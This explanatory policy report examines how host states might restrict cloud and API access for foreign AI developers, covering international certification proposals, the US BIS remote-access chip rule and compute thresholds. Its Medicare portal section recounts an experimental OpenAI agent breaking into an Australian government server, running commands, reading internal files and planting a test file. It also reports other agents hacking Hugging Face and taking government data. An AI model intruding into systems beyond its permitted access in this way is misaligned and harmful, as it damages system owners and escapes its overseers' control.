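# Restricting cloud and API access for AI developers whose home regulators fail to oversee them

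## How AI services cross borders and who supervises their developers

An AI service often spans several countries. A company in one country trains the model, a data centre in another runs it, and many of its users live elsewhere. Supervision is still mostly national. The country where a developer is based, its home state, has the most direct power over it, because the offices, the staff and usually the money are there. A host state is a country where people use the service, or whose companies supply the developer with computing power. The developer may have no premises there for the authorities to inspect and no one for them to fine.

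If the home state supervises its developers poorly or not at all, a host state can restrict access itself. It can order app stores to remove a developer's service, block connections to it, or forbid its own cloud companies to rent computing power to the developer. People disagree about whether it should. Some would base access on the quality of the home state's oversight, and others on where the company is headquartered. A third group would judge each service by what it does, regardless of where it comes from, and a fourth would keep access open.

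### The path of a request

Suppose an accountant in country A types a question into a bookkeeping app. The app's maker has no AI model of its own, so it pays for one through an API, an interface that lets its software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. It may buy that access from a reseller or a cloud company's marketplace instead of from the model's developer. A network operator in country A carries the question abroad to a data centre in country C. The model runs there on machines the developer rents from a cloud provider, and it returns an answer within seconds. The developer is in country B, where it trained the model and sets the terms of use.

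Each of these companies can stop the exchange, and each leaves some way round.

| Who | How it can stop the service | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Refuses requests from country A or closes the customer's account | Copies of the model that other people already hold |
| Cloud provider | Shuts off the developer's machines | The same model on another provider's machines |
| Reseller or marketplace | Ends its own customers' access | Other resellers, or a direct contract with the developer |
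| App store | Removes the app in country A | The website, and apps already on people's phones |
| Model download site | Takes the files down | Earlier downloads and copies on other sites |
| Network operator | Blocks the service's addresses | Traffic through a virtual private network, which hides its destination |

The download site matters only for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. If the bookkeeping company downloads such a model and runs it in its own office, the accountant's question never leaves country A. The developer in B and the data centre in C play no part in answering it, so cutting them off would not affect her use of the model.

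Country A has more legal power over some of these companies than others. The network operator needs a licence from A, and the app store probably has a subsidiary and revenue there, but the developer may have neither. The data centre is subject to country C's laws, and the cloud provider that owns it may be headquartered in yet another country with its own export laws. So A can order a block at home fairly quickly, but switching off the machines requires another government's help or a company's voluntary cooperation. Cloud providers seem the natural place to enforce restrictions, though they may know little about who uses their machines and for what.

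### Two directions and three triggers

A state can restrict a foreign developer in two ways. It can block the developer's access to domestic users, as country A does when it blocks a website or orders an app removed from a store. Or it can deny the developer domestic computing power, as country C or the state where the cloud provider has its headquarters could do. Blocking access protects people in one market but leaves the developer in business everywhere else. Denying computing power could affect the developer's customers in every country, but only if the developer cannot rent equivalent machines elsewhere. It also does little for users in the state that imposes it if the developer moves its model to another country and keeps serving them from there.

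Restrictions differ in what triggers them as well as in their direction. An oversight-based restriction applies because the home state fails to supervise its developers or to cooperate with foreign regulators. A headquarters-based restriction applies because of where the company or its ultimate parent is based, however strict the supervision there; a US computing rule of November 2026 works this way. A restriction can also depend on how the product behaves, whoever made it. The European Union's powers over AI models are of this kind, as is China's requirement that companies file a security self-assessment with its internet regulator before they deploy a model.

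The triggers are easy to confuse because one company can set off all of them. Several governments keep the tools of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, off official devices and cite national security. That reason could refer to the company's location, to what the app does with data, or to what Chinese regulators leave unchecked, and each problem has a different remedy. A developer can correct its product's conduct by itself, but it can escape a headquarters-based restriction only by moving or selling the business. To escape an oversight-based restriction, it needs its own government to change a law or practice, which it can only lobby for.

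Oversight is also an imprecise guide to how dangerous a particular product is. A restriction based on oversight alone would block a careful developer from a country with weak oversight, while allowing access to a reckless developer whose home regulator is good.

### What it means to fail at oversight

"Inadequate oversight" can mean any of three things:

- The home state has no rules. No law there obliges a developer to test its models, secure them or report accidents, so the developer can cause harm abroad without doing anything unlawful at home.
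- The home state has rules but no capacity to enforce them. Its regulator lacks the staff, technical skill, legal powers or independence to find out what developers are doing.
- The home state refuses to cooperate with foreign authorities. It may supervise its developers competently for its own purposes and still decline to answer another country's questions, share evidence or act on a complaint.

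A country can fail on one of these and do well on the others, so a host state would have to know which failure it faced before choosing a response. Threatening to cut off access makes some sense against a government that could cooperate but chooses not to, and much less against a regulator that cannot recruit engineers, where training and shared testing would probably do more good.

No government appears to have published a list of countries whose oversight of AI it considers inadequate on any of these grounds. Global Network Initiative's *“Hard” Governance in AI Deployment*, part of a survey by an alliance of technology companies, investors, academics and rights groups, describes a wide range of state measures, including the European Union's bans on particular uses, compulsory evaluations of models, the limits on DeepSeek, and the blocking of some AI services by Russia, Turkey and China.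 The motives it records are national security, control of information, and compliance with domestic law on content and data. None of the measures depends on how well a developer's home state supervises it.

### The Medicare portal breach

Australia faced the host state's problem in June 2026. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, had assigned research to an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser). The agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). It was an experimental model for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

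Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released by the Australian government in November, to reconstruct what followed. The agent failed to get non-public data from a federal health institute, then turned to a statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. This happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. Most other accounts give the date as 18 June, which it still was in San Francisco.

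The incident went unnoticed for 54 days. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it on 11 August while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, because other OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a US company whose site distributes AI models. OpenAI told Australia 30 days later. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, when the incident was already in OpenAI's internal records, but that formal notice came only a week after the meeting.

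The notice came by email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, to a mailbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff at Services Australia saw it the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact "low" and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. In the meantime, a ministerial briefing had described the incident as having no regulatory implications, and officials were planning to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without their agreement.

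Australia's own agencies were also slow. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed it. But until 10 September, Australia's knowledge of the breach depended on what one foreign company chose to look for and disclose. Information Age's timeline of those months does not show any US authority finding the incident or passing on word of it.

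On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear, and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had delayed speaking to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said nobody had gone to a minister because staff had seen a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, an answer he called "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

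Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports Kwon's admission that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. By then, the company had confirmed that its agents had taken data, some of it non-public, from at least five federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents acted in unintended ways. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time and will report incidents at once, even with partial information. He said the company had reported a more recent breach in New South Wales to the state government within 48 hours. Dave Orr of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, testified that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian case.

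The committee had to take much of this on trust. Services Australia compared OpenAI's account of the portal breach with its own server logs, but it could not search OpenAI's records for breaches the company had missed or left out. A home-state supervisor with the power to demand those records could, in principle, search them on behalf of every affected country.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The agency wants marketing material, privacy policies and documents on incidents in which AI agents entered corporate and government systems without authorisation.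 It also plans to seek testimony from top executives, according to an unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in the same week.

The FTC is investigating risks to consumers. The United States has its own reasons to be interested, since OpenAI's models also interacted unexpectedly with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites. At the start of October, when Keith (2026) described the investigation in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. There is no documented US finding about the Australian portal, nor any documented US help to Australia's investigators.

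The case is strong evidence that a host state can depend on a foreign developer's candour, but much weaker evidence that the United States belongs on a list of deficient supervisors. The United States has some rules, including the FTC's general powers over unfair and deceptive practices and a California law, SB 53, that puts transparency and safety obligations on developers of the most advanced models. Yet Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that companies could still decide for themselves whether to disclose an incident like this one. Subpoenas are evidence of some capacity to enforce, though they came four months after the breach and only after OpenAI had disclosed it. The public record contains neither an Australian request for help nor an American refusal. The Trump administration has attacked Australia's rules for technology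 companies, and Washington called one set of user-safety plans "censorship", but opposing regulation is different from withholding evidence about a hack.

The case also shows a limit of cutting off access. The agent ran inside OpenAI and reached the portal over the open internet, as any visitor could, and was not a product on sale in Australia. The breach could have happened in the same way even if Australia had already blocked ChatGPT and removed it from every app store. Withdrawing access could have served only as a threat to make the company behave better in its own laboratory.

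Australia does have leverage. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) noted that when news of the breach broke, OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships with planned data centres that would be among the country's largest and were still waiting for government clearance. So far the government has chosen to set conditions. On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator and a set of legal standards for every company that has frontier models, the most advanced kind, and wants to operate in Australia. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the requirements include security controls throughout a model's development, management of serious risks and rapid notice of incidents, with financial penalties that the government has yet to specify.

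That is conditional market access, meaning permission to operate only on stated terms, and it depends on what a company does, wherever it is based. It is not yet law, and legislation is due in 2027. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the breach, but on incident reporting it has agreed only to consider a mandatory deadline. OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

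## The case for tying access to the home state's oversight

Australia's committee had no way to search OpenAI's records for itself. A host state can test a finished product, but only the home state can inspect the laboratory that developed it. The home state may have little reason to do so when the revenue stays at home and much of the harm falls on people abroad. An oversight-based restriction would give it a reason by making its developers' foreign sales depend on how well it supervises them.

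Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a detailed design in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Most of the twelve co-authors came from universities and research institutes, and two worked at Microsoft, a large cloud provider. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies or models. Certified countries would trade in AI with one another and restrict that trade with uncertified countries. The scheme concentrates on frontier models that could threaten public safety and leaves out military AI, where the co-authors expect agreement to take much longer.

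Proponents would judge countries rather than individual developers because they fear a race to the bottom, in which each government regulates its developers lightly for fear that others will. Certifying countries would also spare each host state from examining every foreign developer separately. Judging whole countries is unfair to careful developers in poorly supervised ones, but people abroad have no good way to distinguish them from reckless developers there, because nobody with the power to inspect their records has done so.

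### From a minimum standard to a trade ban

The first step is a minimum standard. Governments would have to agree only on a set of shared dangers and on the least that a government should do about them. Their laws would not need to be identical, and Trager and colleagues expect the European Union, the United States and China to keep disagreeing about privacy, for example. Even this limited agreement could be hard to reach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the jurisdictions it covers tend to prohibit AI activities either absolutely or conditionally and rarely use both methods. The IAIO design allows for such differences, but an assessor would still have to decide whether one country's flat ban and another's permit system protect people equally well.

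The IAIO would then assess whether each country has put the standard into law and can reliably enforce it. A country with an excellent statute but no inspectors would fail. Similar grading has already begun outside government. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries' rules for AI agents into five tiers and reserves the top two for countries whose regulators have acted.

Countries that pass would receive a certificate and keep it only while they comply. Penalties would come from the IAIO's members rather than the IAIO itself. Members would write two restrictions into their own laws, much as the United States can bar a country's airlines when that country supervises them badly. One would ban imports and sales of AI products from uncertified countries. The other, optional in the design, would ban exports of specialised chips, models and other inputs to those countries.

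The accountant in country A uses a bookkeeping app that relies on a developer in B and a data centre in C. If A and C have certificates and B does not, A's import rule would keep the app off the market for as long as it used B's model, and chipmakers in certified countries could not ship advanced chips to B. The developer might move its service from C to a data centre in a fourth, uncertified country, but that country could not buy new chips either. The main argument for having both restrictions is that each closes a route the other leaves open.

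The import rule could go well beyond AI services. One version would require that any AI used to develop a product be trained in a certified country. A carmaker that used a model trained elsewhere to design a part could then lose its export markets, and carmakers are often better than AI companies at getting a government's attention. But it is hard to see how customs officers would know which model was used. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further to cover it. In an appendix, they argue that trade law leaves room for both restrictions.

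### Three licences and the link to cloud access

The paper sketches one set of standards the IAIO could adopt, under which a certified country would have to run three kinds of licence. The thresholds are examples from 2023, and the first is measured in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model.

| Licence | Illustrative threshold (2023) | Main conditions |
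|---|---|---|
| Developing and deploying a large model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Tell the regulator beforehand about the training method, data and hardware; have the risks evaluated; prevent unauthorised copying |
| AI developer | Training above a set amount of computing, with no figure given | Prove that systems are secure; follow guidance on sharing models; show a record of compliance |
| Data centre or its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre-quality chips | Account for chips bought; protect models from attack; report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes; refuse unlicensed developers and projects |

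The first figure soon became outdated. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twenty times the threshold, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025). When Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024, he saw 10²⁶ emerging as the usual threshold, a hundred times the IAIO example. Regulators would have to keep adjusting the number. Raising it keeps the burden on a handful of companies. But as training methods improve, a developer can reach the same dangerous ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it.

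The data-centre licence bears directly on cloud access because an operator would lose it for renting machines to an unlicensed developer. Cloud companies would therefore have to check a customer's licence before providing computing power. The rule applies to operators as well as to individual sites, so a large cloud company could not escape it by spreading its chips across many small buildings, although small independent hosts could still fall outside it. That gap matters more for running models than for training them, since running a model takes much less computing power.

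The design does not specify whether C's regulator could license a developer based in uncertified B. If it could, a careful developer could keep renting machines in C by submitting to C's inspections. But B's government would feel less pressure, and the restriction would depend more on the company's conduct than on its home state's oversight. Refusing the licence fits the incentive argument better but is unfair to careful developers.

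A licence that begins with development has a clear advantage over rules for finished products, because it would probably have covered OpenAI's experimental agent while the agent was still an internal project. However, none of the three licences includes a duty to warn a foreign government about an accident, and Australia lacked such a warning for most of the summer. The IAIO could add this duty to its standards without changing the rest of the design.

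### Why members would apply the restrictions

Each member would prefer to let the others enforce a ban, because enforcement burdens the country that does it while everyone shares the benefits. This is the usual free-rider problem with international sanctions. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying a country only if it writes the restrictions into domestic law, and withdrawing its certificate if it stops applying them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, lists the import ban among the standards a certified country must meet, with the export ban as a possible addition.

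In an example with invented numbers, ten countries are certified and one, B, is not. B's developers cause harm abroad. Proper oversight would cost B 12 a year and spare its own people harm worth 4, so B does without it. If all ten certified countries refuse B's AI products, B loses sales worth 50. Oversight would then be worth 54 to B, because it would also prevent that loss, and would still cost 12.

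Each of the ten members gains 10 a year from buying from B. Every country that refuses to buy adds to the pressure on B, which lowers the expected harm to each member by 3. If all ten refuse, each avoids harm worth 30 and gives up trade worth 10, so it ends up 20 better off. But a single member's own refusal loses it 10 in trade and spares it only 3 in harm, so it does best by buying from B while the other nine refuse.

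Now suppose that a member that buys from B loses its certificate, and therefore all AI trade with the other nine. That trade is worth 40, of which 34 is with one very large market. The table shows how much better or worse off a smaller member is than if it traded freely with everyone, assuming the other members apply the ban.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Member applies the ban | Member ignores the ban |
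|---|---|---|
| Ban is voluntary | −7 (loses 10, gains 3) | 0 |
| Ban is a condition of certification | −7 (loses 10, gains 3) | −40 |
| Same condition, after the large market leaves | −41 (loses 10 and 34, gains 3) | −6 |

The member applies the ban only when it is compulsory. In the last row, the large market gives up its certificate, so the remaining members have to restrict AI trade with it as well. A certificate that used to protect trade worth 40 now protects only 6, and keeping it means giving up 44, so other members leave too. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key state could set off such a cascade, leaving a voluntary agreement or none at all. The compulsory version would also take more political will to launch.

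One reason for choosing trade as the means of pressure was a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component were more likely to achieve their aims. The finding is encouraging but hardly decisive, because governments may sign trade treaties mainly when they already expect to profit, and a safety treaty with a trade penalty attached is a different kind of agreement.

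Making enforcement compulsory also shifts part of the free-rider problem to certification. Someone has to withdraw the certificate of a member that quietly stops applying the ban, and if that member is the United States or China, the others may prefer to overlook the breach. Trager and colleagues doubt that the great powers' interests are close enough for the IAIO to work as a United Nations body. They suggest an independent non-profit organisation or a public-private partnership instead, possibly with board seats for the countries most advanced in AI. Reserved seats might persuade those countries to join, but would also give them a say over their own certificates.

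The United States is the hardest case. When O'Keefe (2024) surveyed the industry in *Chips for Peace*, the leading frontier developers and the largest cloud providers were all American. Australia could not credibly threaten to do without them, so the scheme would give Australia leverage over the United States only after the United States had joined. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, takes a hopeful view of the same fact, arguing that if the United States and China adopted an agreement like this one, other countries would have a powerful incentive to sign. The review compares this trade incentive to the European Union's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems out of the EU market. The comparison shows that a big market can set conditions for entry, but not that it can make a foreign government build a regulator, because the Act's test is whether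 the system complies.

The threat is much more believable against a smaller country that hopes to attract developers by leaving them alone. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. It would depend on foreign chips and customers, and certified countries would lose little by refusing to sell it chips or buy from its developers.

### Countries that cannot supervise alone

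A country might also fail because it cannot afford a regulator, and a trade ban would punish it for being poor. To avoid this, the IAIO would, at a government's request, monitor that country's developers using its own specialists and report what it found. The home state would keep the power to fine a company or revoke its licence. Many countries could share one expensive technical staff, and a small country could be certified without first building its own agency. There is a precedent in aviation, where experts from several countries went to Kyrgyzstan to help fix a safety problem found by an audit in 2016.

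The service would be for rich countries as well as poor ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* identified nine dedicated AI regulators, five of which had no enforcement powers, including the British, German, Indian and Australian institutes. Those countries might still pass an assessment, because other agencies there may be able to act against a developer. But Australia, the injured party in the Medicare case, might have struggled to get a certificate before it announced its new regulator. If the assessor applied the standard strictly from the first day, the scheme could have very few members, so a long transition period, with help for those that ask, seems unavoidable.

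The IAIO's monitoring achieves little if the home state ignores its findings, so Trager and colleagues would recognize a state as fully compliant only if the IAIO's work there is credibly linked to penalties. Monitoring also needs funding. O'Keefe notes that arms-control bodies have persistently been short of money and sees no guarantee that governments would be more generous here.

### Keeping industrial secrets

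An inspector who can judge whether a model is safe may also learn how the company built it. Governments with leading developers would not want those details to reach an international office where rival states have staff. Trager and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle, and it is one reason they want the IAIO to judge regulators while the regulators deal with companies. In the Medicare case, the IAIO would have asked whether a US authority had the powers and staff to search OpenAI's training logs, and left the search itself to that authority.

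This arrangement does not remove the problem, since the people who write the standards need technical knowledge too. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the IAIO should probably lower its licensing threshold, but the company and its government would have strong reasons to keep the discovery secret. The IAIO might be able to estimate the improvement from the computing power used and the model's test results, without seeing the method. It could also copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and shows intelligence from national governments only to a few staff under confidentiality agreements. As a last resort, a country could recommend a standard without explaining why, though other members would be less likely to accept it. According to the paper, some governments would withhold information anyway.

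Protecting developers' privacy leaves everyone else less certain that the developers are properly supervised. A government that wants to protect a national champion could show the assessors a well-staffed regulator while making sure that it never examines the company closely. O'Keefe thinks this temptation threatens any scheme that relies on states to supervise their own industries, particularly if those states come to treat frontier AI as a national security matter. He would combine inspections by an international body with reviews by other members, and he expects powerful countries to use their intelligence services as well.

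Belfield would have an international agency monitor companies and data centres directly. It would begin by comparing what companies publish with what independent testers find, then add remote checks that show whether chips are in use without revealing what they are computing. On-site inspections would come last, perhaps after many years. His agency would be harder to fool than the IAIO but more likely to leak information. He treats the two designs as points on a spectrum. A certifier could reasonably start by assessing regulators and ask for closer inspection where it had grounds for doubt.

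### Starting with a smaller club

A worldwide agreement on standards may never come, so Trager and colleagues suggest that a few aligned governments could start by setting standards among themselves. This smaller group would agree faster and share sensitive information more readily. But countries outside it would have less reason to regard the standards as legitimate, so Trager and colleagues treat the group as a stage on the way to a wider system or as a stricter layer within it.

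O'Keefe describes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies, which he says contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the advanced chip supply chain. Members would regulate their frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and stop outsiders from undercutting them. Their restrictions on outsiders could extend beyond chips to large amounts of cloud computing and the trained parameters of dangerous models. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

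Belfield proposes a narrower restriction, a Secure Chips Agreement. Countries could not import large quantities of the most advanced chips unless the international agency he proposes had found their supervision of frontier AI adequate. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control chip production, would have to enforce it. Stockpiling would not help a country for long, because newer chips would soon overtake the ones it had stored. But a developer could keep serving customers with the chips it already had, so the restriction would affect future models much more than current services. It also depends on AI progress continuing to require ever more computing power, and Belfield acknowledges that his case is much weaker if that stops being true.

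*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition with a more drastic aim. Its members would restrict frontier research at home and keep chips from countries outside the agreement. They would respond to a dangerous project abroad with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could escalate to disrupting it by other means. The plan lists countries outside the agreement and secret projects run by members among the main threats to its success. Secret projects are also a threat to any certificate that relies on what a government reports about itself.

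Critics ask what the leading countries would gain from sharing their technology. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a Harvard comment that broadly supports O'Keefe's plan, raises the possibility that recipients would contribute nothing in return, or turn the technology against its suppliers. O'Keefe similarly worries that members might collect chips and models and then leave. But his list of possible benefits includes subsidised access to models that are already running, which the supplier can end if the recipient defects. API access could serve as a reward as well as a sanction.

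Such a club invites a complaint familiar from nuclear treaties, that it divides the world into countries that may have a powerful technology and countries that may not. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, to resent the restriction if they have no effective regulation of frontier AI. He replies that chip controls already exist and that his agreement would at least give a country a way to have them lifted. On smuggling, he similarly argues that existing controls already create the same temptation, and he judged in 2024 that the amounts smuggled were small. These replies are good for a country already under chip controls, but less persuasive for one that can now buy chips freely and would face a new test.

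The most serious objection to a club concerns China. JOLT Digest warns that excluded countries could learn to make their own chips and form a rival coalition, and recommends inviting countries that could become self-sufficient even if they are not entirely like-minded. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, on the meetings of 2026, supports this concern by describing Chinese ambitions to build an alternative structure for governing AI. Belfield thought the agency would more likely form without China, but argued that his agreement would still offer China a route to chips that existing controls deny it. China could use that route only if members were willing to certify a rival that met the standard. O'Keefe leaves open whether his club should admit only democracies. If it did, developers in other countries would lose chips and cloud access however well their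 governments supervised them.

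## The case for restricting access by a company's headquarters

The United States already limits developers' computing power without considering how well their governments supervise them. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers and foreign data centres have needed a US licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to a company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

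The official argument for this is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the rule and argues in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that a rival with enough computing power could train and run AI models that help it develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. BIS had already warned data centres in May 2025 that training models for companies from embargoed countries could serve military intelligence or weapons programmes there, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'-Based Enforcement* (2025).

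BIS (2026) described the rule as a way to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on shipments. Defenders of a headquarters test can add two arguments that BIS did not make in its announcement.

One argument for restricting access by headquarters is that a rival government's supervision cannot be relied on. The certificates that Trager and colleagues propose would require that government to admit assessors and punish its own leading companies. If the concern is that the government will use the models for war, its AI regulator is part of the state that the restriction is meant to guard against. Good supervision might even increase this risk, because officials who can inspect every laboratory can also find the work most useful to their army.

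The other argument is that a company's headquarters is easier to verify than the quality of its regulator's oversight. A chip supplier can usually find out where a customer's parent company is based, but it could not judge whether China's internet regulator examines models competently, and governments would argue about the answer for years. However, the checks that BIS now demands suggest that establishing who is behind a company can also be hard.

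### From buying chips to renting them

BIS has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau, wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed the extension on 31 May 2026, after its decision to drop a different chip rule had left some doubt about it.

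These controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips but apparently not from renting time on them. BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to the user, which put the service outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to data centres built to serve customers in China, and probably to smuggling.

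The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to any data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from the restricted countries. Under US export law, a sender who is aware of a high probability of this counts as knowing it. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips are delivered, its operator also needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them. The law firm WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centres run by US companies.

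In the example of the accountant's bookkeeping app, suppose country B is under a US arms embargo and the developer there rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from the data centre in C. Renting out that many chips requires a US licence, so the operator in C has to apply to BIS. If BIS refuses, the developer must find other machines or stop answering the accountant's questions, even though neither A nor C has restricted anything. Opening a subsidiary in A would not help, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent would still be in B.

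National Law Review points out that the text of the rule does not cover chips in US data centres, because they have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore, in principle, rent computing power in Texas that would require a licence in Malaysia. US authorities can at least inspect machines on their own territory, but the military argument applies wherever the computing power is located.

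BIS also says that its 2023 control already covered some rentals. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's view that the older rule applies when a restricted company buys the chips or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS wants companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Lawyers dispute the interpretation, and also whether BIS has the statutory authority to license a computing service at all.

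### Converting the threshold into chips

The licence requirement starts above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8).

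A data centre's total TPP is the sum of the TPP of all its chips that are available to restricted companies. The table uses National Law Review's approximate figures for each product.

| Nvidia hardware | TPP per unit | 12,000,000 ÷ TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,832 | 757.96 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 333.33 | 334 |
| B300 chip (newer) | 54,000 | 222.22 | 223 |
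| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 3.09 | 4 |

So four racks of recent hardware are enough. The number will fall as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

A cluster just below the limit of 12,000,000 TPP could perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at eight-bit precision. Assuming the chips achieved 40 per cent of that in practice, they would need roughly 13 months to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4, or about twice as long at sixteen-bit precision. Training a model at the 10²⁶-operation threshold that Belfield saw emerging would take more than five years even at eight bits. The limit therefore makes it impractical to train a frontier model on one unlicensed cluster, but still allows developers to train smaller models and run finished ones.

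An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings. BIS adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites that share computing resources and work as one system, even if their only connection is digital. But BIS counts computing power at one centre or linked group, so the total does not obviously include chips that the same customer rents from unconnected companies. Training one large model across all of those chips would probably link the sites, though running a separate copy of a finished model at each site might not.

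### Checking the customer's customers

Some companies would reach the threshold through an intermediary. BIS counts computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. According to a BIS explanation quoted by Holland & Knight, this includes computing power provided to a customer from elsewhere that trains models for such a company, helps to train them, or provides models to it. The last case could matter a great deal for API access, because a developer in an unrestricted country might itself trigger the licence requirement if it rents enough chips abroad to provide a model to a Chinese business. It is unclear how BIS would divide the chips between that business and the developer's other customers.

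To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a supplier must obtain the results of the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give them to BIS. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a restricted country, which is meant to catch companies that restructure or spin off a subsidiary to avoid the rule. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping.

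Suppliers that ship without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change of use would require one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. For data centres, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends contracts that forbid resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit and suspend customers.

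A company's headquarters can be harder to verify than they seem, because a registered address is easy to find but the chain of holding companies, resellers and model suppliers behind it is not. Still, a supplier can ask its customer for ownership records, and where a company is based is usually a question of fact, while whether a foreign regulator is good enough is a matter of judgment.

### Shopping recommendations and existing contracts

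BIS makes one exception based on what the AI does. A restricted company does not need a licensed data centre for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop or posts on social media, because BIS does not think it poses the same threat. The computing power must be used only for that purpose, and the supplier has to report the arrangement. A system that also generates text, images or software does not qualify. Because this exception depends on the product rather than the company's headquarters, someone will have to check that computing power rented for recommendations is not used to train a chatbot.

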